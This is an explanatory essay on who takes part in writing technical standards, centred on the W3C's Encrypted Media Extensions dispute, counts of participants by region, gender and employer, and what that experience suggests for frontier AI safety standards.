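# Participation gaps in web standards bodies and in the making of frontier AI safety standards

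## How technical standards are made, and what a frontier AI safety standard is

A technical standard is a written set of rules for how a product, process or service should work. Standards fix the gauge of railway track, the dimensions of a shipping container and the commands that a web page can use to play a video. They are written by organisations called standards bodies, where engineers, companies, officials and occasionally campaigners argue over a draft until enough of them can accept it. Most people affected by a standard never see the draft. A participation gap exists when a group's share of the participants is well below its share of the people affected. Researchers have found such gaps at the bodies that write web standards, where participants have mostly been men, mostly come from North America or Europe, and mostly represented large companies. Governments and AI companies are now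 writing safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, partly in similar committees.

### Why a voluntary standard can bind

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules for common and repeated use. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi use this definition. They also mention a wider one, which includes any rule from an expert body that works as a standard in practice, but consider it too broad for their purposes. Studying who writes the rules for frontier AI requires the wider definition, because industry groups and government institutes issue guidance and benchmarks that, according to Roberts and Ziosi, often serve the same purpose as a formal standard.

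Nobody has to follow a standard in either sense. *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) takes its title from internet engineers' stock reply to newcomers who expect enforcement. Nottingham points out that for every success like HTML, hundreds of published specifications never caught on.

A company can still have little choice about following a standard. Anyone who builds a website needs it to work in the main browsers, and browser makers mostly write down what their software does in standards documents. Governments favour consensus standards when they buy products. Law can create a stronger incentive. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, is legally presumed to comply with the Act. A company can show compliance in other ways, but it then has to make the case itself. Big customers can also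 put commercial pressure on their suppliers by requiring certification. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will do much for AI, because buyers in so many sectors use the same few models that no single buyer has much leverage.

### From proposal to publication

ISO develops standards in fixed stages. The national bodies on the relevant committee first vote on whether a proposed standard is needed internationally. A working group of experts then drafts the text, the committee comments, and the experts redraft, sometimes several times. Once the committee agrees on the content, every national body in ISO receives the draft, collects comments at home and votes. A final yes-or-no ballot comes before publication. Roberts and Ziosi say the process takes 18, 24 or 36 months. Most standards bodies review a published standard at least once every five years, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British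 initiative.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the web's main standards, called Recommendations. *The Crisis of Standardizing DRM* (Halpin, 2017) describes the process at the time. Staff held an open workshop and drafted a charter, members approved the charter, and a working group wrote the text. The text became a candidate for Recommendation once the group considered it complete and each feature had been shown to work across at least two pieces of software. Members then voted. W3C has since cut one stage, so members now review the candidate text directly (W3C, 2025).

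### Consensus and voting

Both procedures include votes, but participants spend far more time seeking consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. Under W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023), part of the rulebook in force until August 2025, a group has consensus when a substantial number of participants support a decision and nobody sustains an objection. Silence counts as abstention. If an objector won't give way, the chair can still record the decision as long as the group has considered the objection fairly, and the objector can then appeal. A group should vote on substantive matters only to break a deadlock, and each organisation then has one vote, however many people it has sent.

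The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose standards mostly cover the networking layer beneath the web, does not vote. Instead, its chairs look for "rough consensus". As Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, a chair must judge whether the group has truly answered an objection, not how many people raised it. A group might therefore lack rough consensus with a hundred people for and five against, yet have it with five for and a hundred against. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum to gauge opinion in the room.

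Governments have encouraged standards bodies to decide by consensus. Nottingham (2024), in *Consensus in Internet Standards*, collects American, European and World Trade Organization texts that favour it, and the European one requires the absence of sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests". Taken literally, that includes people who don't attend, but a chair mostly hears from those who do. The W3C lets non-members as well as members lodge a formal objection, but they have to know about the decision first. Nottingham also describes "consensus by exhaustion", in which the people willing to persist decide by default because everyone else has tired of waiting. Those who persist are probably company employees, judging by one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, who contrasted specialists on big technology companies' payrolls who spend 80 hours a week on standards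 with civil society experts who struggle to find five. A consensus rule therefore protects a small minority that keeps attending much more than a large group that never attends.

### Four kinds of body

How much of the experience with web standards applies to AI depends partly on who may join a standards body, who votes in it and who pays for it.

| Kind of body | Who may join | Who votes | Who pays |
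|---|---|---|---|
| Company consortium (W3C) | Organisations, plus invited experts | Member organisations, one vote each | Members, through annual fees |
| Body of individuals (IETF) | Anyone who turns up | Nobody; chairs judge consensus | No member dues; the non-profit Internet Society has run its accounts |
| Federation of national bodies (ISO, IEC, CEN-CENELEC) | National standards bodies, which nominate experts | National standards bodies | Buyers of the published standards, among others |
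| Government office or industry group (CAISI, Frontier Model Forum) | Officials, or the companies that the group admits | No open ballot | Taxpayers, or the member companies |

The W3C admits companies, charities, universities and government agencies, but has no class of membership for individuals. Its fees depend on a member's revenue, type and country. W3C's *Membership Fees* lists example annual fees for April 2026 of $1,905 for a small company in India, $7,900 for an American non-profit and €59,500 for a large French company. Each would have one vote.

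People take part in the IETF as individuals, and the IETF AIPREF Working Group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF* treats this as a guiding norm of the community. Their employers may still be named. Resnick's essay on consensus, for example, lists Qualcomm below the author's name on its first page.

At ISO and the IEC, experts draft standards in working groups, acting in their own right rather than as national delegates, and each country then casts one vote on the result. Their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, works this way. In Europe, JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act.

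The last row of the table covers both government institutes and an industry group. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government office that tests frontier models and works on AI standards. Britain and several other countries have similar institutes. The Frontier Model Forum is a group of AI companies. All of these bodies can publish guidance faster because they don't need outsiders to agree to it. They may still ask for outside views. NIST, the US standards agency, for example, has run a pilot in which a wider public comments on early drafts before they go to the formal committees. Roberts and Ziosi found civil society participants sceptical that commenting without full participation would change much.

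### What a frontier AI safety standard would contain

By 2024 the formal bodies had written mostly about terminology and had begun work on risk management, but little of it was aimed at frontier models, according to the policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The brief lists gaps including safety thresholds, shared testing methods, incident response plans, and independent scrutiny by outside experts. A frontier AI safety standard would combine these, setting out which dangerous capabilities a developer must test for and how, what result counts as too risky, which safeguards the developer then needs, what it must report and to whom, and how an auditor checks all of this.

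Suppose a standard addresses the risk that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer might compare what novices can do with and without the model. If the difference exceeds the agreed threshold, the developer would delay releasing the model until it has safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's files. The developer would also send the test results to a regulator, report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, and let an auditor repeat the tests. Developers already publish their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, which cover many of these steps. A standard would apply the same text to several developers, and none of them could change it alone.

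An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether two programs that follow a web interface specification work together. A browser maker that ignores the specification ends up with a browser that breaks websites, and loses users. Roberts and Ziosi call rules of this sort interconnectivity standards and note that companies adopt them with little prompting. Safety standards, by contrast, deal with externalities, the harms that one party's conduct imposes on others. Skipping the biological tests doesn't make a model worse at answering questions, so its customers notice nothing. Roberts and Ziosi argue that companies therefore have weaker incentives to write robust safety standards together, or to follow them, without outside pressure.

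Testing alone cannot settle what a standard should require, because some of the answer depends on law and values. In Roberts and Ziosi's study of fairness in language models, one interviewee observed that a standard built on the American four-fifths rule, a rough test for discrimination in selection, would be illegal to deploy in Britain. The study did not cover dangerous capabilities, but thresholds for them seem to raise the same difficulty. Engineers can measure how much a model helps an amateur, but how much help is too much depends on how much risk people will accept, and on which people one asks. The 2024 policy brief recommends that a group of like-minded governments set safety thresholds, because such standards reflect their "risk appetite and values". It leaves less contentious work, such as shared methods for interpreting what goes on inside a model, to a globally inclusive body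 such as SC 42. Under that plan, the fewest countries would settle the question that most depends on values. The brief justifies this on grounds of speed and expertise, rating the inclusive body low on both, though these ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

The contrast with the web has limits. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), the W3C standard that lets a browser play copy-protected video, worked across all the major browsers, but people still fought over it for years on privacy, security and copyright grounds.

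### Three ways to count who takes part

Researchers can measure participation by counting members, office-holders (people elected or appointed to a post) or contributors (people who speak or draft), and the same body can look quite different depending on which group they count.

Membership is the easiest measure of participation to count, but also the one that overstates it most. Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, found that about 21% of the W3C's member organisations had nobody in any of its groups in 2024, yet a membership list would count them the same as active members. Counts of office-holders cover far fewer people. In the IETF, the area directors, who each oversee many working groups, make up less than 1% of active participants, according to *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023), so a few appointments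 could transform the leadership figures without changing the wider population. For SC 42, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists 17 posts, held by people from 11 countries, while Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries. Nobody from South America held a post, and the only holder from Africa was a South African convener who represented a partner committee.

Contributors come closest to what most people mean by taking part, but the method of counting them can change the result a lot. Gupta (2016), in *(Lack Of) Representation of Non Western World in process of creation*, looked up the 48 people who had written about EME on one W3C mailing list and found nobody from Asia. Halpin counted the members of the EME working group by the home country of each person's organisation and put Asia at about a third. These figures describe different groups, so they don't contradict each other. Counting only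 people who post misses any engineer who sits in a working group for years without posting, and counting by headquarters treats an engineer in Bangalore who represents a Californian company as American.

This complicates any comparison with AI. The W3C and the IETF keep public archives of their discussions, so researchers could count the people who wrote in them. Many bodies working on AI standards publish very little about who proposed or drafted a text, so Roberts and Ziosi had to rely on interviews. Comparing contributors to web standards with SC 42's member countries will make the AI committee look more diverse, partly because one measure counts people and the other counts countries.

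People disagree about whether the participation gaps in web standards bodies recur among those who set safety rules for frontier AI, and whether it matters if they do. One view is that the same imbalance will carry over, since taking part requires the same time, money and expertise as before. Another is that national voting and public funding make the two cases too different to compare. A third is that the decisions happen elsewhere, because AI companies write the frontier rules outside open bodies, in their own frameworks and perhaps soon in a standards body that they would run themselves. These views differ on whether a group's absence changes what a standard says, and on whether the people with committee seats or the firms that implement the standard decide the outcome.

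## The Encrypted Media Extensions dispute and who took part in it

Companies that stream films usually protect them with digital rights management (DRM), software that lets a customer watch a film but not copy it. In the early 2010s web browsers had no built-in DRM, so viewers had to install a plug-in, an extra program such as Adobe Flash or Microsoft Silverlight. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) removed the need for a plug-in. The W3C took more than five years to approve EME. In W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate*, its chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, called the argument one of the most divisive in the organisation's history. Two researchers counted the people who took part, so we can compare what the participants argued about with who they were.

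### How EME works

EME is a set of commands that a web page can give to a browser. When someone plays a Netflix film, the video arrives scrambled, and the browser notifies the page's script that it needs a key. The script then requests a content decryption module (CDM), a piece of software whose workings are secret. The CDM produces a licence request, which the script forwards to the streaming company's server. If the customer may watch the film, the server sends back a licence with the key, the script passes it to the CDM, and the CDM unscrambles the video. EME standardises the messages between the page, the browser and the CDM, but leaves the CDM's internal design to its maker. Google makes a CDM called Widevine, which Firefox also uses, and Microsoft makes PlayReady. Every browser that supports EME must also support a basic system called Clear Key, but Clear Key leaves the keys readable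 in the browser, so it is of little use to a film studio.

Both sides drew on this design. The W3C maintained that EME was not DRM, since the standard contains no copy protection and a browser maker can ignore it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, replied that a browser could follow every W3C Recommendation and still be unable to play a Netflix film without permission from a CDM's owner. Both statements are accurate. The standard made DRM work across browsers but let a few companies decide which browsers could use it.

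### From proposal to covenant

On 21 February 2012, Adrian Bateman of Microsoft sent a draft of EME, developed with Google and Netflix, to the mailing list of the W3C's HTML Working Group. Ian Hickson, the editor of the HTML specification, replied the same day that the proposal was unethical and would not provide robust protection anyway (Hickson, 2012). *HTML5 spec editor slams Google & gang's DRM bid* (2012), a news report from that week, included his further complaint that the content decryption module (CDM) was a plug-in under another name, when HTML5 was supposed to get rid of plug-ins.

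The W3C had held workshops on DRM since 2001 but had never started a DRM working group, partly because so many companies held patents on DRM systems. EME avoided the patents by leaving out the CDM. It also avoided the membership vote that a new working group would have needed, because the HTML Working Group's existing charter let it take on extensions. The group's chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, approved the work, and a task force was formed. Halpin writes that the outside world did not notice, though Hickson's objection had already made the news.

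The W3C published a first public draft of EME despite a petition against it from the Free Software Foundation and others. EFF joined the W3C in 2013 to fight EME from inside and filed a formal objection. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had the final say as the W3C's Director. He overruled EFF and decided that playing protected content was within the HTML group's remit. EME then moved to a separate HTML Media Extensions Working Group. Halpin dates the move to 2013, but when EFF reported Berners-Lee's ruling that year, it still expected EME to stay with the HTML group. Netflix began using EME in 2013, four years before the W3C approved it.

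In January 2016, EFF changed its demand and offered to stop opposing EME if the participants signed a covenant, a binding promise not to sue certain people. The working group's charter was due to expire on 31 March, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, and the W3C needed its members' approval for a new one.

The covenant was a response to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. Section 1201 forbids breaking a DRM system, and companies can sue people who break one even for a lawful reason. A researcher who wants to show that a CDM has a security flaw may have to break it first. EFF supported the proposal with testimony from researchers who had dropped projects for fear of the law. One was Jay Radcliffe, a security consultant with diabetes, who had not tested several insulin pumps on a lawyer's advice. He considered the untested pumps too unsafe to wear and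 injected insulin by hand instead.

Under the text EFF published, participants would promise never to sue anyone under the DMCA's DRM provisions, or similar laws abroad, for breaking an implementation of EME, releasing a version that didn't comply with the standard, or revealing a flaw. The promise was modeled on the W3C's patent policy, under which members let anyone use their patents in W3C standards without payment.

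The covenant covered more than security research, though people on both sides described it as protection for security researchers. The promise about non-compliant versions would also have protected a rival company that built its own player for EME video. The promise about breaking an implementation made no exception for pirates, though companies could still have sued them under ordinary copyright law. EFF's resignation letter described a milder bargain, under which companies could still use the DRM laws against anyone who had also broken another law. The W3C stated in 2016 that the version its members considered differed from the one EFF had made public. These differences make it hard to know exactly what the members turned down.

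It's also unclear how they turned it down. The W3C says that a task force spent several months on the proposal, members exchanged hundreds of emails, and a large majority did not want the covenant or a variant that another member had suggested. EFF says that nobody ever put the question to the membership. Halpin, who worked for the W3C at the time, also writes that it never held a formal vote. The W3C may have polled its members informally and treated the result as decisive, which would fit both accounts, but outsiders can't check because the members' discussions were confidential.

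Halpin plausibly attributes the refusal to the covenant's terms, which would have asked companies to give up grounds for suing and offered them little in return. A company that signs the patent policy also gives up some rights, but it gains protection from every other signatory's patents. In April 2016 the W3C let the work continue without the covenant, and the Free Software Foundation organised the first street protest against the W3C.

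### Approval, appeal and resignation

Disagreement over the covenant was still delaying EME. In January, Le Hégaret (2017), a W3C manager, told the working group that the Director accepted that the technical work was stable but that the lack of agreement on protecting researchers remained an issue. In March, the W3C asked its members for a final review of EME. Halpin describes the resulting vote as nearly tied.

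Berners-Lee approved EME on 6 July 2017. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) sorts the members' complaints into seven objections and gives his answer to each. He had the editors gather the security and privacy requirements for CDMs in one place. He left the question of standardising the CDM itself to a later version. He agreed that libraries would struggle to archive encrypted films, but blamed copyright law and ruled the point out of scope. He overruled the demand for a covenant because he thought a minority of members should not block work the group was chartered to do. The W3C did recommend that companies not use the DMCA against researchers, and invited them to adopt guidelines to that effect. According to Halpin, the guidelines found no support.

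W3C members could appeal a decision by the Director if more than 5% of them requested a vote, which meant 24 of about 475 members. EFF was the first to try this, and at the end of July Mercier (2017), the W3C's head of communications, announced that enough members had joined the request. EFF (2017) had wanted the ballot to ask whether the W3C should negotiate a covenant before publishing EME. The ballot instead asked members to approve or reject the decision to publish, so members that wanted both EME and a covenant could not vote for that.

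In August 2017, the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that develops blockchain software and whose staff also do security research, published its formal objection in *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation* (Pitts, 2017). Most other members did not make their positions public. The vote closed in mid-September with 108 members for publication, 57 against and 20 abstaining (W3C, 2017).

The 185 members who took part made up about 39% of the membership, and the 108 who approved about 23%. Excluding abstentions, supporters won by nearly two to one. But some 290 members did not take part, and if 52 of them had voted against EME, objectors would have outnumbered supporters. The W3C did not reveal how each member voted, so nobody outside it can tell whether the absentees were mostly small organisations, or whether the vote split by region or industry. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C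 After DRM In HTML Is Approved* reports conflicting accounts of this secrecy. The W3C told a reporter that it had asked members whether they would make their votes public and that all declined, but EFF's representative, Cory Doctorow, knew of no such request and said EFF would gladly have agreed.

The W3C published EME as a Recommendation on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned from the organisation in response.

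### The arguments for and against

Berners-Lee made the W3C's case in *On EME in HTML5* in February 2017. He argued that people want to watch expensive films, that the owners of those films insist on DRM, and that the W3C has no power to forbid it. If the W3C refused to work on DRM, companies would build it elsewhere or move viewers to apps, so he thought the useful question was which kind of DRM harmed users least.

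He compared the options by how much a film company could learn about its customers. A company that sells a DVD never finds out whether anyone watched it. If the company streams the film through EME, it learns that a customer unlocked the film, but the browser can stop the CDM from reporting anything else. A phone app can record which scenes the customer watched, and can build a profile of them if they let it read their calendar. An app on an ordinary computer may be able to do worse. Sony had once installed spyware on people's computers along with its copy protection.

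Plug-ins also had a poor security record. *“Consumer Advocates” Oppose Web Standard That Would Improve Privacy and Convenience* (2017), by ITIF, a think tank that supported EME, cites more than 1,000 reported vulnerabilities in Flash. Firefox, by contrast, ran its CDM in a sandbox that allowed it only to pass video to the browser. Plug-ins also came with their own video players, some of which couldn't pause or fast-forward properly, whereas EME used the browser's player.

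The privacy and security arguments both depend on the sandbox, and EME did not guarantee one. Berners-Lee acknowledged that the specification didn't define how to sandbox a CDM, though Firefox and Chrome both sandboxed theirs. The July decision conceded that the standard could not technically enforce complete protection for users as long as CDMs stayed closed. Halpin doubted that the sandboxes would be secure. Browsers at the time often ran several websites in the same memory area, so a flaw in the CDM might expose data from unrelated sites.

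EFF's main point was that a sandbox's security depends on the people who test it, and the DMCA made testing risky. The law exempts security research, but Halpin considers the exemption hard to use, because researchers lose its protection if they publish a flaw in a way that might help someone copy films. The safe course is to tell only the manufacturer, which may do nothing. EFF's best example was Widevine. Google bought the company behind it in 2010, but no independent researcher examined it closely until 2016, when David Livshits found it easy to defeat. Livshits worked in Israel, which has no ban on breaking DRM. This fits EFF's claim that the law deters researchers elsewhere, though one case can't prove it. Halpin knew of no lawsuit over EME by the end of 2017.

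On accessibility, the two sides largely addressed different questions. The W3C tested whether people could still access captions, transcripts and audio descriptions in an encrypted film, and found that they could. EFF agreed that EME left room for such material, but asked who would produce it. No group of volunteers could watch all of Netflix to warn people with epilepsy about flashing lights, but a short program could detect them if it could read the decrypted video. Programs that generate subtitles automatically would need the same access. Such programs would have needed the covenant to be legally safe, but the July decision does not mention them.

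The two sides disagreed less about how DRM affected fair use, the American rule that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as teaching, commentary or parody. A CDM has no way to distinguish a teacher preparing a clip from a pirate, so it stops both. Berners-Lee acknowledged this, and also faulted DRM for preventing users from keeping a backup copy. He still thought these were reasons to change the law, and that people would keep buying protected films regardless. Objectors replied that a standard working in every major browser would spread DRM to places where it had previously been too much trouble to use. They also disliked losing the option, which users had with plug-ins, of declining to install software they distrusted.

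ITIF dismissed most of the opposition as hostility to DRM itself. That fairly describes the Free Software Foundation's position and EFF's initial one, but not EFF's position after January 2016, when it was prepared to accept EME in return for the covenant. Jaffe, by contrast, credited the critics with improving the specification's security, privacy and accessibility, even though they failed to get the covenant.

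### Counting the participants

Hardly anyone in this debate represented the regions where most people live. Harsh Gupta noticed this while interning at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, and decided to measure it. Gupta searched the archive of the HTML Working Group's public mailing list from August 2010 to May 2016 for emails with "EME", "encrypted media" or "DRM" in the subject line, and found 472 emails from 48 people. Gupta then used their social media profiles and personal or employers' web pages to work out their region and gender.

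None of the 48 came from Asia, Africa or South America, which according to Gupta have almost 80% of the world's population and more than 60% of its internet users. Forty-seven were men, and the one woman sent six emails.

Halpin counted the members of the HTML Media Extensions Working Group by their organisations' home countries. The group had 273 members, but Halpin left out 70 invited experts, who take part without representing a member organisation.

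| Region | Gupta: share of 48 senders | Gupta: share of 472 emails | Halpin: share of working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Europe | 90% | 97% | 66% (United States and Europe) |
| Asia | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 10% | 3% | One member, from Australia |
| South America | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Africa | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Halpin's and Gupta's figures for Asia differ partly because Halpin's include members who never wrote and Gupta's don't. Gupta's count also leaves out anyone who posted only on the Media Extensions group's own mailing list. Halpin found 3,427 emails there, about seven times as many as in Gupta's sample, although some probably dealt with the group's other video standard.

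Gupta's filter will also have missed some people. The W3C often avoided the word "DRM", and its *Perspectives on Encrypted Media Extension Reaching First Public Working Draft* deliberately used "content protection" instead. The filter would not have caught an email with only that phrase in its subject line. A count of senders on the Media Extensions group's own mailing list would show whether its Asian members spoke up or mostly listened.

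Even if Halpin is right that a third of the group was from Asia, those participants added little breadth, because they came mainly from large companies, including Baidu, Samsung and Sony, and none were from India. IPTV Forum Japan, an industry body that had already built EME into a Japanese television standard, congratulated the W3C on the outcome.

Both researchers found that companies with a stake in DRM dominated. In Halpin's count, browser and DRM makers made up 53% of the working group, while civil society groups, trade associations that favoured DRM, and accessibility experts each made up 4%. Traffic on the group's mailing list spiked whenever civil society groups tried to stop EME from advancing.

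A longer version of Gupta's study sorts the 48 senders by their employer's interest. Nine people from content providers, such as Netflix, sent 186 of the 472 emails, or 39%. Fifteen people from DRM makers sent another 100. Gupta found no security researchers. This somewhat overstates their absence, because the study would count a security specialist at Google as a DRM maker's employee. But independent researchers, whom the covenant was meant to protect, seem to have made their case mainly from outside. More than 100 of them signed EFF's petition.

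Neither researcher was a neutral observer. Halpin had been on the W3C's staff, had campaigned against EME since 2013, and resigned over it. Halpin complained that the working group had ignored a proposal to switch EME off by default. Singer (2017), Apple's standards manager, replied that the group had discussed it at length and disagreed. Halpin also described the participation figures as preliminary and planned a fuller analysis that would include the invited experts. Including them could lower the corporate share, because people without a member organisation behind them are probably less likely to work for a browser maker. Gupta's figures are easier to trust, since Gupta published the code and anyone can repeat the count on the W3C's public archive. But they cover a small part of the discussion, and they are the only source for the finding about gender.

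### Indian law and the charge of digital colonialism

Gupta used India to show what an absent country might have contributed. It is a good example because India's parliament had settled in May 2012, three months after Bateman's email, the central question in the covenant dispute.

Section 65A of India's Copyright Act makes it a crime to break a DRM system only if the person intends to infringe copyright (Krishnakumar and Saha, *India's new copyright law*, 2012). The section has exceptions for encryption research and for security tests authorised by the system's owner. Unlike the DMCA, it doesn't ban making or distributing tools for breaking DRM.

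The law is less clear than Gupta's one-sentence summary suggests. Gupta relied on Prakash's *Technological Protection Measures in the Copyright (Amendment) Bill, 2010*, which examined the text before it passed. Under one clause, anyone who helps another person break DRM for a permitted purpose must record that person's name, address and reasons. Prakash could not tell whether this applied only to a friend who installs the software or also to the programmer who wrote it, and pointed out that a free software project has no way to keep such records. Krishnakumar and Saha found no penalty in the final Act for failing to keep them.

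The milder covenant that EFF described in 2017 would have let companies use DRM laws only against people who had also broken another law. An Indian participant could still have told the working group that India already had a similar law. The covenant's supporters could then have cited a large country that protected DRM without punishing people who had no intention of infringing.

Prakash's essay suggests a second contribution that somebody from India might have made, which was to ask the W3C to include in EME a way for people with a legal right to use a work to get access to it. Indian law may allow a blind student to break a film's DRM so that it works with a screen reader, but the student still needs the skill or software to do so. Spanish law dealt with this by requiring copyright holders to help people who have a right to use the work. Gupta adds that saving a film to watch later mattered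 more to people with slow connections, and to the 37% of Indian internet users who went online at cybercafés in 2010, than to people with fast broadband at home.

An Indian participant might equally have supported EME. An engineer from a large Indian studio, for example, could have joined the working group and agreed with Netflix. Krishnakumar and Saha attribute the DRM provisions partly to lobbying by media companies and partly to pressure from the US Trade Representative, which publishes an annual list of countries whose copyright protection it considers inadequate. Gupta's count can show that no Indian wrote on the mailing list, but not whether an Indian participant would have supported or opposed EME.

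The Just Net Coalition, an alliance of several dozen organisations and individuals from different regions, made a harsher version of the argument in an open letter to Berners-Lee in April 2017. It accused the W3C of enabling "a new form of digital colonialism". The coalition argued that EME would in effect impose American law on the whole world, including countries whose parliaments had deliberately rejected parts of the DMCA. It also argued that the poorest people would lose access to material they might otherwise have had cheaply or for free. It said the W3C should let the studios move their films from the web to apps if they threatened to do so.

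The charge goes too far as a statement about law, because EME did not change section 65A, and an Indian court would still apply it to an Indian who broke a CDM. The coalition had a stronger case about EME's practical effect. A CDM blocks copying in Delhi just as it does in Los Angeles, whatever the local law permits, and most people can't get round it. Berners-Lee, writing in a personal capacity, gave some support to the coalition's wider point when he observed that the United States had put a lot of energy into persuading other countries to adopt laws like the DMCA.

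The advice to let the films go is harder to defend on behalf of poorer users. They would have had to choose between giving up the films and installing apps that, according to the W3C, could spy on them more freely. The coalition thought a web without DRM justified this, but neither the coalition nor the W3C had asked these users.

The coalition, which had no vote, also explained that it was writing a letter because most of its members could not afford the W3C's fees or the travel to its meetings. Bollow (2017) told the working group that 25 organisations and 189 individuals had endorsed the letter by the end of April.

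## Who takes part in web standards bodies today

The people who argued over EME, a single standard, seem to have been typical of the W3C as a whole. Most people in the W3C's groups still represent large companies, and about two-thirds represent American organisations. The W3C's elected bodies have changed more. North Americans held every seat on its Advisory Board in 1998 and hold three of eleven today.

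### Office-holders at the W3C

The W3C has reported the gender and region of its office-holders every year since 2018. According to *Diversity*, the W3C web page that gathers these reports, it doesn't collect such data on ordinary participants, to protect their privacy.

The reports cover four bodies, and the latest report (Mercier, 2026) describes their roles. The Advisory Board guides the staff on strategy and conflict resolution. The Technical Architecture Group (TAG) looks after the web's overall design. The Board of Directors, which dates from late 2022, has the final say on the organisation's direction. A management team runs the organisation day to day. The table compares the earliest figures for each body with those W3C (2026) published in June 2026.

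| Body | Regions, first year | Regions, 2026 | Women, first year | Women, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Board (from 1998) | 9 North America | 3 North America, 4 Europe, 4 Asia-Pacific | 0 of 9 | 2 of 11 |
| TAG (from 2002) | 8 North America, 1 Europe | 3 North America, 5 Europe, 3 Asia-Pacific | 0 of 9 | 3 of 11 |
| Board of Directors (from 2023) | 3 North America, 3 Europe, 5 Asia-Pacific | 3 North America, 3 Europe, 4 Asia-Pacific | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
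| Management team (from 1999) | 50% North America, 32% Europe, 18% Asia-Pacific | 46% North America, 27% Europe, 27% Asia-Pacific | 17% | 55% |

The Advisory Board's regional makeup changed slowly. North Americans still held six of its nine seats in 2013. By 2018 each of the three regions had three seats, and in 2022 and 2023 people from Asia-Pacific held six of eleven. Europe had no seats in 2023 but has four now.

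Women's share of the same board rose and then fell. The board had one or two women every year from 1999 to 2015, and four among its nine members in 2017 and 2018. In its first diversity report, in June 2018, the W3C admitted that the board's gender diversity had "never been great" but noted a recent improvement. The board grew to eleven seats in 2019, but the number of women stayed at four until 2022 and has since dropped to two, even though the W3C has asked its members since 2021 to consider diversity when they nominate people.

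The TAG had no women until 2011, its tenth year. Its lasting shift away from North American members came after 2014, although the 2018 report dated the group's regional improvement to 2013, when its members looked for new candidates. North Americans dropped from six seats to four in 2013 but held six again in 2014.

The Board of Directors' regional spread comes partly from its rules. Members nominate people for most seats, but each of the W3C's partner institutions, which have been in Europe and Asia, picks one director.

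Only the W3C's management team has as many women as men, up from 7% women in 2011. This may be partly because the W3C chooses its own managers but depends on members to nominate candidates for its elected bodies. Judging by the percentages, the team has about a dozen people, so a few departures can change its makeup a lot. Asia-Pacific's share of the team fell from 50% to 25% between 2024 and 2025.

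None of the tables has a column for Africa or Latin America. For the Advisory Board, the TAG and the Board of Directors, the three columns add up to the total membership in every year, so they cover everyone. Either nobody from Africa or Latin America has ever held one of these seats, or the W3C counted them under another region, as it might have counted a Mexican member under North America.

### The people in the groups

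Xavier and two colleagues at NIC.br, which runs Brazil's internet domain registry, supplied some of the information missing from the W3C's own reports. In July 2024 they downloaded the W3C's public records of nearly 200 groups. The records list each group's participants and their organisations. The researchers then looked up where each member organisation had its headquarters.

American organisations had 2,245 people in these groups, or 65.7% of all member representatives. Chinese organisations came next with 8%. In the same year, North Americans held only five of the eleven seats on the Advisory Board. A likely reason is that each member organisation has one vote, so a company can't win more seats by sending more people.

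The four organisations with the most people in the groups were Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, all American browser makers. Google had 693 people, about a fifth of all member representatives and three times as many as Microsoft. Without Google, the American share would still be about 57%.

Large enterprises, a broad category that includes every for-profit company with more than 250 employees, supplied 69% of the representatives. The researchers used a language model to sort organisations into sectors, and it correctly classified 87% of the 60 they checked by hand. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but errors at that rate are unlikely to change the finding that large enterprises supplied the majority.

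The researchers classified participants by their employer's headquarters, not by nationality, so the American share probably overstates how many participants live in the United States. It better indicates whose interests they represent, since their employers pay for their time. Gupta looked up individuals instead of employers and found that 62.5% of the people who wrote about EME were North American. That is close to the 2024 figure, although the two studies counted different things.

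### How concentrated participation is

Some W3C groups are open to anyone, while others admit only members, staff and invited experts. The member-only groups matter more because they include the working groups, the only groups that can produce Recommendations. Half of the representatives in them came from 20 of 397 organisations.

Only 303 member organisations had anyone in any group, so some of those 397 must have been non-members, presumably the employers of invited experts. Leaving them out would have made the top 20 a slightly larger fraction of the total, but participation would still have been very uneven.

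Xavier and colleagues measured this unevenness with the Gini index, which economists mostly use for incomes. It is 0 if every organisation sends the same number of people, and approaches 1 if a single organisation sends nearly everyone. The index was 0.68 for the member-only groups and 0.44 for the open ones. Doubling the index gives the average difference in size between two delegations picked at random, as a multiple of the average delegation's size. This multiple was 1.36 in the member-only groups and 0.88 in the open ones.

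Far fewer organisations take part in the member-only groups than in the open groups, so the researchers checked whether the smaller number could have produced the member-only groups' higher index by chance. They repeatedly drew 397 organisations at random from the open groups' data, recalculated the index each time, and estimated a 1.1% probability of a result as high as 0.68. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that the membership fee may select for large organisations, or for those that most want to influence standards.

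The fee may well matter, but this comparison can't isolate its effect. A browser maker would have good reason to send more people to the groups that write the standards even if membership were free. The index also leaves out organisations that don't take part. It would be zero if only twenty huge companies took part and each sent ten people.

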